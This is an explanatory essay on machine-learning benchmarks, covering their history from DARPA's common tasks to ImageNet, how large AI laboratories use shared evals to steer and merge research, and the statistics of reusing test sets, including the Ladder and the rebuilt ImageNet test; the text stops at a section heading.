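# Benchmarks as a way to coordinate large AI research organisations, and how far they can be trusted

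## What a benchmark is and how research came to be organised around them

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, publish benchmark scores when they release a new model. They also run benchmarks throughout development, mostly in private, to check whether a change has improved the model. Their staff usually call such tests "evals", a word that also covers tests the company never publishes.

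### The parts of a benchmark

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a paper in the philosophy of science, list four components:

- a task, which states what the model has to predict;
- a standard body of data, split into a training set for building models and a test set for scoring them;
- a metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a number;
- a public leaderboard, which ranks models by that number.

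One example of a benchmark is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits that dates from 1998. Each test item is an image, say of a handwritten 7, stored with the correct answer. The model receives only the image and has to reply with a digit from 0 to 9. Only 7 counts as correct, and there is no partial credit for a similar-looking digit such as 1. The usual version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, *Fairness and Machine Learning*, 2021), so a model that misreads 80 test images has an error rate of 0.8%. Yann LeCun, one of the creators of MNIST, kept an informal leaderboard on his website. In February 1999 its entries ranged from 12.0% error for a very simple method down to 0.7% for a neural network.

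In symbols, take n test items with inputs xᵢ and correct answers yᵢ. The measured error of a model f is

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Researchers care less about this number than about the error the model would make, on average, over an endless supply of new items from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make the measured error a fair estimate of it. The test items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be independent draws from one source. And there must be enough of them. Somewhat weaker conditions can do, at the price of wider error margins.

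Benchmarks for language models don't always have all four parts. The model has usually been trained on other material already, so many benchmarks include only a test set. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) accordingly defines a benchmark as one or more datasets paired with a metric, which a research community has adopted as its common framework. A company's private eval has an internal table of results instead of a public leaderboard.

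### Some vocabulary

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a vast body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers turn the model into a useful assistant by training it on example answers, feedback on its replies, and tasks that a program can check. Along the way, they save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can score any of them on a benchmark.

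A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. MNIST has been saturated for a long time. Current methods classify about 99.87% of the digits correctly, which leaves about 13 mistakes in 10,000 images, and a ranking based on 13 odd-looking digits is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. It means the test items are not independent of the model, as they should be, and it is hard to rule out for models trained on the web. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, compares it to exam preparation in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In his comparison, a worse model may score higher because it was better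 prepared for the test.

The terms construct validity and external validity come from the theory of psychological testing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. In *Devising ML Metrics*, the Center for AI Safety describes the aim of benchmark design as a microcosm that is useful for the broader problem but simple enough to work on. Construct validity then depends largely on whether the microcosm resembles the broader problem. External validity is the degree to which a result holds on other data or in other settings. The handwritten digits in MNIST came partly from US Census Bureau employees and partly from high-school students, so one question of external validity is whether a model that can read the employees' digits can also read the students'.

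Goodhart's law is that once people work towards a measure, it becomes a worse measure. A familiar example is a school that teaches to the test.

### From one company to a whole field

Shared test data is nearly as old as AI research. Bill Highleyman, who wrote his 1959 doctoral thesis on machine reading of handwritten characters, mailed his dataset to other researchers. But organising research around such data grew out of a dispute over funding.

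*Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's (2010) obituary of a pioneer of speech recognition, describes the influence of John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories. Pierce chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation, and in 1969 he published a letter that did similar damage to speech recognition. He thought the field ran on glamour and deceit. He complained that the work had "been an experience, not an experiment": a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody learned anything from the failure.

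Frederick Jelinek joined IBM in 1972 to work on speech recognition. His group compared alternative algorithms on stable training and test sets, with metrics calculated automatically by a computer, so they could see whether an idea lowered the error rate. In 1986 Charles Wayne, who was starting a speech programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, adopted the method and had whole research groups compete using the same data and metric. The National Institute of Standards and Technology prepared the shared material. One early dataset, TIMIT, held 6,300 spoken sentences from 630 speakers, and its first prototype was released on CD-ROM in December 1988.

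Liberman wrote in the abstract of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011) that DARPA organised most of its speech and language research around such "common tasks" from 1987. By his account, the scheme began as a safeguard against fraud but also turned out to be very good at helping researchers communicate and explore a large space of possible solutions. Newcomers no longer had to invent a problem and collect data, and groups that disagreed about theory could still understand each other's results. In *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, Liberman calls the common task a new way to "organize and manage" research and development.

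Researchers did not welcome it at first, and many said the constant testing made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten. Kenneth Church, another language researcher, recalled in a passage that Barocas and colleagues quote that people who had objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour. Church called this hill climbing. The researcher makes a small change, keeps it if the score rises, and tries again. Researchers were now using the funder's method of inspection as a tool in their own work. Liberman credits the method with letting a very large number of small improvements accumulate over decades, until speech recognition and machine translation worked tolerably well without any major breakthrough.

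Accounts differ on how the programme affected funding. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, hold that Wayne restarted it, and that no other kind of programme could have won money in America at the time. Quanta Magazine, in *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), says instead that DARPA's 1987 benchmark helped to bring on the "AI winter", a long slump in interest and funding, by showing that the best AI systems could not beat crude statistical methods. The first account is probably more accurate for speech and language, because Church was a researcher through those years and he, like Barocas and colleagues, puts the slump before Wayne's programme.

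Liberman and Church both admired the programme. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a study based on interviews with language researchers, reports more mixed views. The older researchers remembered a small field where "everybody knew each other" and personal trust kept quality up. The interviewees disagreed sharply about benchmarks. Some described them as a way to organise progress once the field had grown too large to rely on personal acquaintance, and several thought that comparing results on common benchmarks had brought people together. Others regretted the change. They said that ideas that did not score well straight away, including neural networks, lost funding, and one complained that a typical paper now had to "get another 2%" and the bold entry in the results table.

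The statistician David Donoho later strongly endorsed the method, which Liberman had called the "common task framework". *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) repeats Donoho's list of its ingredients: public training data, a set of enrolled competitors, and a referee who scores their entries on test data they cannot access. Donoho argued that machine learning had succeeded essentially in the fields that had applied this framework systematically. The correlation is striking, but a common task is also easiest to set up in fields with plenty of data and clear right answers.

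The Netflix Prize shows more directly how a leaderboard can help researchers compare methods. From 2006 to 2009, the film-rental company offered $1 million for better predictions of its customers' ratings, and 5,169 teams submitted 44,014 entries. The contest made a technique called matrix factorisation well known. Researchers had proposed it for film recommendations in 1998, but according to Barocas and colleagues, its advantage over the usual methods was not apparent until the leaderboard existed.

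### ImageNet and the language benchmarks

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was the benchmark that made the practice famous. Its organisers ran a yearly competition from 2010 to 2017 in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat the other entries by a wide margin and set off the rise of deep learning, the family of methods behind nearly all current AI.

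On the earlier digit benchmarks, support vector machines, a rival method, had performed about as well as neural networks, and Barocas and colleagues count this among the reasons why interest in neural networks dwindled in the 1990s. Benchmark scores had helped lead researchers away from what proved to be the stronger method, and they returned to it when ImageNet, a harder test, showed a clear difference between the two. ImageNet served well for nearly a decade, and its ranking of models largely held on other image data.

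Language benchmarks followed: GLUE, a bundle of sentence-understanding tests; MMLU, 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects; and SWE-bench, which asks a model to fix reported faults in real software projects. By the time of Hardt's essay, chief executives were quoting MMLU scores to shareholders. Benchmarks were also becoming obsolete faster. Researchers in the interview study remembered the field spending about twenty years improving its results on part-of-speech tagging, the labelling of words as nouns, verbs and so on. Newer benchmarks lasted only a few years, or even months.

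### The iron rule

Hardt calls the principle behind this way of working the "iron rule" of machine learning, which Freiesleben and Zezulka summarise as "Whatever works, judged by benchmark results." A researcher may borrow an idea from physics, copy a rival's program and change one line, or try a hundred settings at random, and nobody has to explain why the winning method works. In most sciences a new result also has to fit a theory or survive an argument with experts, but under the iron rule a better score on a respected benchmark is usually enough. According to *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate* (2020), this is what makes the common task framework attractive, because it offers a fast way, with low barriers to entry, to settle debates about which algorithm is more useful.

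The drawback is that research organised this way depends entirely on the test. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls the benchmark the "only mechanism that moderates the community's scientific activities". Barocas and colleagues argue that trial and error is sound as long as the testing protocol is robust enough to withstand the pressure on it. Statistics textbooks therefore advise researchers to keep the test set locked away and use it only once, at the end, but machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet and used them thousands of times. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they should have failed in theory but worked for a long time.

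### A field and a company

Benchmarks coordinate two different kinds of group. One is a research field, such as speech research in the 1980s, whose members work for different employers and choose their own problems. Nobody has the authority to set a common direction for them, but a public leaderboard gives them one.

The other is a single large company, the main subject of what follows. An AI laboratory has managers, but it also has hundreds of researchers whose changes all go into the same few models, and no manager can judge each change by reading about it. Jelinek's group at IBM, an early and much smaller case, used scores to guide its work well before DARPA spread the practice. Unlike a field, a company can keep its tests secret and decide to replace a bad one. But it is more vulnerable to a misleading benchmark, because the mistake goes into the model on which everyone builds, whereas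 some groups in a field will be working on something else when a public leaderboard misleads.

The company also needs the score for a different purpose. *Compass and Certificate*, from the Stanford AIMS Lab, distinguishes scores that guide development from scores that certify a level of ability. According to the paper, a score used for guidance has to show direction, but its level can be imprecise. A laboratory choosing between two versions of its model can therefore use a test whose absolute numbers mean little, provided that the better version reliably scores higher. This comparison fails when the test is saturated, because both versions score near the top, and it becomes unreliable when people game the test, because the higher-scoring version may be better only at the test. Can one set of scores still direct the work of many researchers under these conditions?

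## How a shared score coordinates a large AI laboratory

Scores can direct the work of many researchers only if they are part of the daily routine of building a model. To judge by what staff of the large laboratories say in public, that routine is a cycle of five steps:

1. Leaders choose the evals on which the next model should do better.
2. Teams propose changes, such as new training data or a different training method.
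3. Each team tries its change on a small model and scores the result.
4. The laboratory combines the changes that helped into one final model.
5. Leaders pick a checkpoint for release.

The evidence for this is mostly testimony from research chiefs, who describe their own companies in interviews, and from former employees. A few laboratories also publish technical reports on finished models. Nobody has run a controlled comparison of two laboratories with similar staff and computers, only one of which used shared evals to guide its work, so we can learn from these sources how the cycle works but not how much it contributes to a good model.

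### Choosing the target

A leader who wants a better model first has to say what "better" means. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025), a primer for business customers, compares evals to product requirement documents, which software companies use to set down what a product must do before engineers build it. Both turn a vague aim into something specific. The primer's example is an assistant that turns promising emails into booked product demonstrations. A small team of engineers and sales experts collects dozens of sample emails with the replies they would want, reads 50 to 100 outputs from an early version, and sorts the mistakes into types. From then on, "good" means doing well on those examples. An eval also leaves less room for argument than a written requirement, because anyone can run it and get the number.

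Jason Wei, who created two benchmarks that several large laboratories have used, writes in *Successful language model evals* that a key job of a team lead is to "dictate what eval to optimize". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in the podcast interview *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026) that "every capability on the flip side is an eval". When he and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, notice something they want the models to do better, they steer the writing of evals towards it. Chen added that getting everyone to agree on the evals takes a lot of preparation.

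Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, described the same sequence in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*. Google maintains internal benchmarks for abilities its models lack and keeps them out of the training data. Researchers then ask whether the model needs more specialised data, a different architecture or something else. Dean prefers benchmarks on which current models score between 10% and 30%, because they leave room to improve. He thinks further work on a benchmark brings little once scores reach about 95%.

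Dean's example is the handling of very long inputs, such as a thousand pages of text or several hours of video. A popular test hid one fact in a long text and asked the model to find it. Once models could do this reliably at moderate lengths, he wanted to pursue the same goal with new tests that hid several facts or asked questions closer to what people really ask about long documents.

### Trying changes on small models

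Training a large model is expensive, so researchers test most ideas on a small one. Nathan Lambert, who has trained language models at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), writes in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* that the principle is to use the smallest model that provides a reliable signal.

His figures for Tülu 3, a post-training project at Ai2, are among the few published. The project ran from mid-July to 21 November 2024, had more than 20 authors, and started from Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The team scored about 1,000 checkpoints. Hundreds came from experimental training runs, and some were competitors' models or intermediate saves. At least 80% of the experiments used the version with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and typically finished in less than a day on 8 or 32 graphics processors. About 19% used the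 70-billion-parameter version and took two or three days. A handful used the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, and each occupied 256 processors for several days.

This saves money only if a change that helps the small model also helps the large one. Lambert found that post-training results now carry over "extremely well" to larger models, although these may need less data and gentler settings.

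In pretraining, laboratories have fewer chances to check. Lambert writes that teams must fit all their improvements into a few big runs a year. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that one such run occupies a whole data centre for months. That leaves room for few full-size trials of individual changes. Cohere, which builds models for businesses, therefore chose the mix of pretraining data for its model Command A through ablations on smaller models, which are experiments that add or remove one ingredient to measure its effect, according to *Command A* (2025).

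Google develops its Gemini models in much the same way. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Dean says that many people run small experiments and present the results, and the leaders may suggest combining promising ones.

### Merging the gains

Laboratories can combine changes by training a single model with all of them. In post-training, a growing number instead train separate copies of a model, each as a specialist in one domain, and then merge them. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) lists Cohere and the Chinese company DeepSeek among these laboratories.

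Cohere trained six specialists: for code, safety, mathematics, languages other than English, answering from retrieved documents, and long inputs. It then merged their parameters. In the basic form of this method, the merged model is a weighted average,

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w₆θ₆,

where θₖ stands for the parameters of specialist k, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. If the result is weak at mathematics, the laboratory can increase the weight of the mathematics specialist and score the new average, with no further training. Cohere went through this twice. It first merged specialists that had learned from example answers. From the merged model it trained six new ones by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, and merged those as well.

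Another method is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate one or more teachers. In *MOPD* (2026), the specialists are the teachers. The student writes its own answers, and the specialist in the relevant domain gives feedback on them. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that combines twelve specialists, explains that a student that only copied its teachers' answers would never practise recovering from its own mistakes.

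The main benefit for the organisation is that teams can work in parallel. According to *MOPD*, each domain team can improve its own data, rewards and settings without waiting for the others or worrying about conflicts with them. If a training run goes wrong, only that team has to start again, whereas every team would have to if all domains were trained together.

Merging can lose some of what the specialists learned. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) measured the loss with six specialists that handled both images and text. Its method kept 97.0% of their average gain, against 79.8% for the best earlier method. The gap was much smaller in a second test with five domains, 97.5% against 94.1%, so the loss depends a good deal on what a laboratory merges. The method requires all specialists to start from the same model.

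Separate training has another drawback. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, points out that a model trained on several domains at once can immediately apply what it learns in one domain to the others. The models' developers still chose specialists for their first attempt at training agents because specialists needed less computing power, different teams could train them on different clusters, and the developers did not have to spend time stabilising mixed training.

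### Choosing a checkpoint

Lambert's 2026 lecture, *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, states that developers base every training decision on benchmark numbers, including which checkpoint to ship. "Every" is probably too strong, because the same lecture says that laboratories still ask people to compare models side by side for qualities that benchmarks can't measure. Cohere used such comparisons to finish Command A, working on its writing style after the second merge until human preference ratings no longer improved. Developers probably use scores to eliminate most candidates, then rely more on human judgement to choose among the few that remain.

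### An invented example

In this invented example, a laboratory has four target evals, which test coding, mathematics, following instructions, and long documents. Each is scored from 0 to 100. Three teams each propose a change and test it on the same small model. The laboratory accepts a gain on one eval only if no other score falls by more than one point.

| Change | Coding | Mathematics | Instructions | Long documents | Decision |
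|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A: new programming data | +4.0 | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 | Accept |
| Team B: extra mathematics training | +0.3 | +5.0 | −2.4 | 0.0 | Reject |
| Team C: longer training texts | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.7 | +6.0 | Accept |
| A and C together, if the effects simply add up | +3.5 | +0.3 | −1.3 | +5.7 | |

The rule catches the damage from Team B's change. Team B works on mathematics and could honestly report a five-point success, since the harm shows up on another team's eval. A rule based on the average of the four evals would have let it through, because the change raised that average by about 0.7 points. Under the stricter rule, Team B knows without a meeting that it can add instruction-following examples to its training data and try again.

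But the laboratory applies the rule to one change at a time, so small losses can accumulate. Teams A and C both pass, but their changes together lower the instructions score by 1.3 points, more than the rule allows for any single change. Ten changes that each cost 0.9 points on the same eval would all pass and could lower the score by nine points. The laboratory therefore has to score the merged model as well, but it may not be obvious which change caused a drop. Effects don't always add up, and two changes that are harmless separately can lower the score when combined. Testing every combination of ten changes would mean training 1,024 models, which is far too many.

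The rule also uses only the four eval scores. If Team A's programming data made the model less likely to answer "I don't know" when it should, the table would look the same. A team could also raise its score with training data that closely resembles the test, and nobody could tell from the table. Some of the smaller differences in score may be due to chance.

Finally, the one-point limit is a judgement about priorities. A company that sells to mathematicians might accept a loss of 2.4 points on instructions for a gain of five on mathematics. The table shows the size of each change, but someone still has to decide whether the trade is worthwhile.

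### Why this works for hundreds of people

In a group of several hundred researchers, a newcomer may not know whose opinion counts. Chen says it usually takes six months to a year to see which new researchers will have the most impact. A shared eval lets colleagues judge a newcomer's change long before then. The newcomer can also run the eval alone and drop an idea that fails without taking up anyone else's time.

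Shared scores also make the work of different teams comparable. If thirty teams each used their own test, each of the 435 pairs of teams would need a way to convert between their results. With common evals, each team only has to measure its change against the current model.

An experiment then settles some disagreements. Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, said in the conversation with The Transcript Desk, "Reality is a great way to get people to agree." Chen says that researchers at OpenAI can overturn a manager's view with hard evidence, and that parts of the company's research plan began this way. But in the interview *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), OpenAI's research leaders, Chen and Pachocki, recall software bugs that can go unnoticed for months and invalidate all of a researcher's experiments. Settling a dispute with a faulty run is worse than leaving it open,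 because people stop looking for the answer.

Teams that share a score still need to talk to each other. Lambert advises laboratories to enlarge teams only where "co-design isn't needed", meaning where one group can do its work without designing it jointly with another. He thinks the people who decide on the final architecture and data are a bottleneck that a company can't relieve by hiring. It can much more easily add people who collect data or write evals. In his account, the core modelling teams at successful laboratories stay small even as the companies grow.

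Trade-offs also become harder to manage as the number of evals grows. Tülu 3 had about 10 targets, whereas Lambert says frontier laboratories, which build the most capable models, have hundreds. With 10 evals, there are 45 pairs in which a change might raise one score and lower the other. With 200, there are 19,900, and a one-point rule would reject almost every change, because some eval will nearly always fall by a point by chance. Lambert writes that best practices for work on this scale are "far from established". His 2026 lecture gives a lower figure of about 50 prioritised evals. Laboratories may have cut their lists, or he may be counting only the evals that researchers actively try to improve. Even 50 is too many for anyone to weigh every trade-off by eye.

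Google's staff also find it hard to merge capabilities into one model. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, who led the conversation about Gemini, said he was surprised by how much effort it takes. He called it "a very difficult juggling act", in which adding one ability often weakens others, which the team then has to repair.

### Evals that researchers will use

A leader can announce a target, but researchers also have to run the eval and believe the result. Wei's essay is mainly about this. Its examples are from the first years of large language models, and he draws his conditions from the evals that caught on and those that didn't:

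- **Size.** An eval should have at least 1,000 examples. With fewer, the score may jump from one checkpoint to the next for no good reason, and researchers will dislike using it.
- **Correct answers and grading.** A researcher who looks into a "wrong" answer and finds that the model was right may give up on the eval immediately. Wei stopped using Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, when GPT-4 became good enough that a mismatch was more likely to be an error in the answer key than in the model.
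- **A single number.** Wei admired the first version of HELM, a broad set of tests, but thought it had far too many metrics. He couldn't think of a great eval without a single-number score.
- **Ease of running.** BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, was one of his favourites. It needed two different kinds of software set-up and took a long time, and he believes that is why few people adopted it.
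- **Managers' support.** People run what their manager values. When Wei created MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, he worked with a colleague from another team at Google, and the eval became fairly popular in that team.

Wei also wants the task to matter and the scores to have room to improve for some time. He offers to run his evals on other people's models, since people tend to promote an eval when their model does well on it.

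Most of these conditions concern whether people will adopt an eval, and an eval can meet them without measuring anything important. People will readily adopt a test with 1,000 clear questions, one score and a quick script, even if it is a poor measure of how the model performs at work. Some influential evals have also broken Wei's rules. Ross Taylor, a former Meta researcher, complained in Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI* that work on reasoning relied far too much on mathematics and code, and that AIME, a popular mathematics test, has only tens of questions.

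Ease of running has become the hardest condition to meet. A multiple-choice test needs little more than a file of questions. An eval for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, needs a working computer environment for every attempt, and sometimes a graphics processor too. According to Lambert's lecture, a thorough run of a modern set of agent evals costs more than $100,000. No team can spend that on each small change, so teams have to use a cheaper test in their daily work and hope that its results agree with those of the full set. This weakens one of the main attractions of a shared score, which is that anyone with an idea can test it.

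### What managers still decide

Evals compare finished experiments, but somebody has to decide which experiments to run. In *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Chen says that every one to two months he and Pachocki go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. The roughly 500 people in the research group learn the priorities partly from what the two leaders say and partly from how much computing power each project receives. More of that power goes to exploratory research than to training the models that OpenAI releases. No common eval could rank a two-week test of new data against an idea that may take years.

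By June 2026, Chen was describing a narrower focus. OpenAI's research divisions, which work on pretraining, reinforcement learning, and alignment and post-training, each tie perhaps three to five bets to the company's main research plan. The leaders assign large blocks of computing power to those bets and give managers a flexible pool for projects they believe in. Much depends on trust in these managers. Chen says they are often the people who have done the best research, so researchers take their enthusiasm for an idea seriously.

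People also look for ways around the allocation system, and Chen says that staff are "very creative" in making backroom deals for processors. A shared eval can help a manager turn down a weak change from a powerful team, but it can't stop that team from getting more processors and so making more attempts.

Lambert warns about this kind of politics in training organisations. He says projects fail when teams force their way into the final model to protect their territory, or when leaders include someone's work just so that the person has contributed. Leaders may also impose a technical choice that experiments don't support. He also warns that "over-indexing on a single model evaluation" will slow or block progress elsewhere. In the invented example, a laboratory that looked only at mathematics would have picked Team B's change as the best of the three.

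Taylor goes further and says that most large language-model projects are "not talent-bound, but politics-bound". He cites Meta's Llama 4 as a failure of organisation. He argues that machine learning is an empirical science, where success depends on quick experiments, good infrastructure and plenty of computing power. Most laboratories have capable people, so when one produces a poor model, the likely reason is that it failed to get them those resources. Taylor acknowledges that he is drawing on limited experience. He also says that all the laboratories, including those with excellent models, are chaotic and change direction every week, so chaos alone can't explain the failures. His view is plausible and fits Lambert's conversations with laboratory leaders, but outsiders have little way to check it.

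A common eval could not have fixed the divided work at Google. Before Gemini, teams at Google Brain and DeepMind were building separate large models. Dean wrote a half-page memo calling it silly to split up the company's ideas and computing power in this way. Scores on the same benchmarks would have let the teams compare their models, but would not have shown that they should build one together.

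### The bet on reasoning models

OpenAI's decision to develop reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, is the clearest case of a decision made before the scores supported it. McGrew says OpenAI began to develop the idea seriously in 2021. It released its first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024. For much of that time, pretraining followed by ordinary post-training was producing better models, and Chen recalls colleagues asking why they should do something else "when you have a machine that works". He credits Pachocki, Ilya Sutskever (then chief scientist) and others with the conviction to carry on, and says it took a lot of steering to get the whole company behind the project.

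Hill-climbing does badly in this situation. A new method competes with an old one that hundreds of people have spent years improving, so it often scores lower at first, and a strict merge rule would then reject it. The leaders had to give the project computing power based on an argument, and this could have gone wrong. Interviews mostly feature projects that succeeded, so they are a poor guide to how often such conviction is justified.

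Scores did become useful once the project was under way. While developing its reasoning models, OpenAI tracked how well they did in programming contests. Chen, who coaches the US team for the International Olympiad in Informatics, remembers seeing on a chart in a meeting that the models had passed his own level. They passed Pachocki's within another month or two. Taylor thinks that the basic idea behind o1 was not new, and that OpenAI succeeded because it had strong base models and ran enough ablations to find a recipe that worked. If he is right, the leaders funded the search because they believed in it, but the researchers still needed scores to guide it.

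## When the ranking of models can be trusted

Moritz Hardt bases his scientific case for benchmarks on the idea that a score used for guidance needs only to rank the better model first. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts most of the usual complaints, including that people game benchmarks and that scores on one dataset don't carry over to another. However, the order of the models often does carry over, and Hardt calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". His best evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers tested whether rankings hold on new data, but language models have since weakened the case.

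### Why statistics predicted failure

Take one model f that its developers finished before anyone looked at the test set. Let R̂(f) again be its measured error on n test items, and R(f) its true error on an endless supply of them. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by more than some margin ε:

P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2ε²n).

For k models, all fixed in advance, these chances at worst add up. The chance that at least one of the k measured errors is off by more than ε is therefore at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Setting this to 5% and solving for the margin gives ε = √(ln(40k)/2n), which works out as follows in percentage points:

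| Models scored | Test of 1,000 items | Test of 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4 | 3.0 |

Scoring a million models only about doubles the margin, because the number of models, k, appears inside a logarithm. If researchers fixed all their models in advance, they could use a test set almost as often as they liked.

But hill-climbers look at each score before they decide what to try next, so the formula no longer applies. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how bad the result can be. A contestant takes a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, submits 1,000 lists of random guesses, and sees the score of each. About half the lists score above 50% by luck. The contestant keeps those and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each lucky list agrees with the answer key slightly more often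 than chance, and the vote adds up these slight advantages. By a rough calculation, the final list would get about 71% of the test questions right, but the contestant would still get only 50% on new ones.

In this attack the gap between measured and true performance grows roughly as √(k/n), without a logarithm. A research team does something similar when it tries hundreds of changes, keeps those that raised the score and combines them. The changes aren't random guesses, but some will have raised the score by luck.

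### The rebuilt ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set to check whether nearly a decade of competition had ruined ImageNet, as this reasoning implies it should have. They followed the original method, using Flickr photographs uploaded in about the same period. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 candidate images and asked them to select those that belonged to a given category. At least ten workers saw each image. The researchers then chose ten images per category so that the rates at which workers selected the new and old images roughly matched. After removing mistakes by hand, they had 10,000 new images.

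Every model did worse, typically by 11 to 14 points. The order hardly changed, as these examples from the test show:

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Chance could explain a difference of only about one point, so the drop had to come from overfitting or harder images. The newest models lost the least, whereas overfitting should have hurt them the most, because their developers had the longest history of scores to learn from. New accuracy was roughly 1.11 times old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories, the factor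 was 1.69.

Harder images are the better explanation for the lower scores. Recht and colleagues made two more test sets from the same pool of photographs, using images that workers had more often selected as correctly labelled. Average accuracy on the set with the most-selected images was about two points higher than on the original test, but on the main new set it was about 12 points lower. Changing how often workers had selected the images thus moved average accuracy by about 14 points, about as much as separated the networks developed after AlexNet.

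Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a form of overfitting that inflates every model's score by the same number of points. This would not change the models' ranking.

They also offer a simple model of how scores can fall while the order survives. Give each model a skill s, and let the difficulty of a test's items follow a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ. The expected accuracy is then

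Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, models with skills of 1.0 and 1.2 score about 76% and 80%. On a harder test with μ = 0.5, they score about 64% and 69%. Both have lost more than ten points, but the second is still ahead, because μ and σ are the same for everyone. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration and not as the proven cause. It depends on the assumption that a single number describes how good a model is.

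### Why the damage was small

One explanation comes from a method that Blum and Hardt designed to protect competition leaderboards, the Ladder. The organiser chooses a margin η and handles every submission in the same way:

1. Compute the submission's error on the test set.
2. If the error is lower than the best so far by more than η, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, as the new best.
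3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

Suppose the best published error is 20% and the margin is one percentage point. A contestant whose new model has an error of 19.4% still sees 20%, and can't tell whether the change helped a little or did harm. A contestant with 18.7% sees 19%. With a margin of η, the published error can fall only about 1/η times before it reaches zero, so contestants see few new numbers and learn little about the hidden answers. Let k be the number of submissions and n the number of test examples. With a suitable margin, the published error stays within roughly (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the lowest true error among the submissions, even if contestants use every earlier score to design their next attempt. This bound grows very slowly with the number of submissions, because k appears only inside the logarithm.

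Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers often follow the Ladder without meaning to. Someone who only checks whether a new model clearly beats the best one so far learns about as little from the test set as a Ladder contestant. This fits what Blum and Hardt found when they reran 1,785 submissions from a competition on the website Kaggle. Contestants had hardly overfitted even under the ordinary rules, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking. The order of the top places meant little in either ranking, because only two of the nine submissions just below the leader were significantly different from it.

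The Ladder's guarantee weakens when many people each track their own best score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If thirty teams in a laboratory each tracked their own best score on the same eval, the guarantee would need about thirty times as many questions as for one team.

Recht and colleagues mention the Ladder and add another possible explanation, that researchers were choosing from a narrow range of models. The researchers trained similar networks by similar methods on the same images, and on CIFAR-10 many of the networks made the same mistakes. A contestant who submits random guesses can match the quirks of a test set in ways that a normally trained network can't. Recht and colleagues' experiments don't show which explanation is more important. The answer matters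 to a laboratory because its staff can decide to ignore small gains, but the range of models they try will grow as they change data and training methods as well as architectures.

### Different pictures, same order

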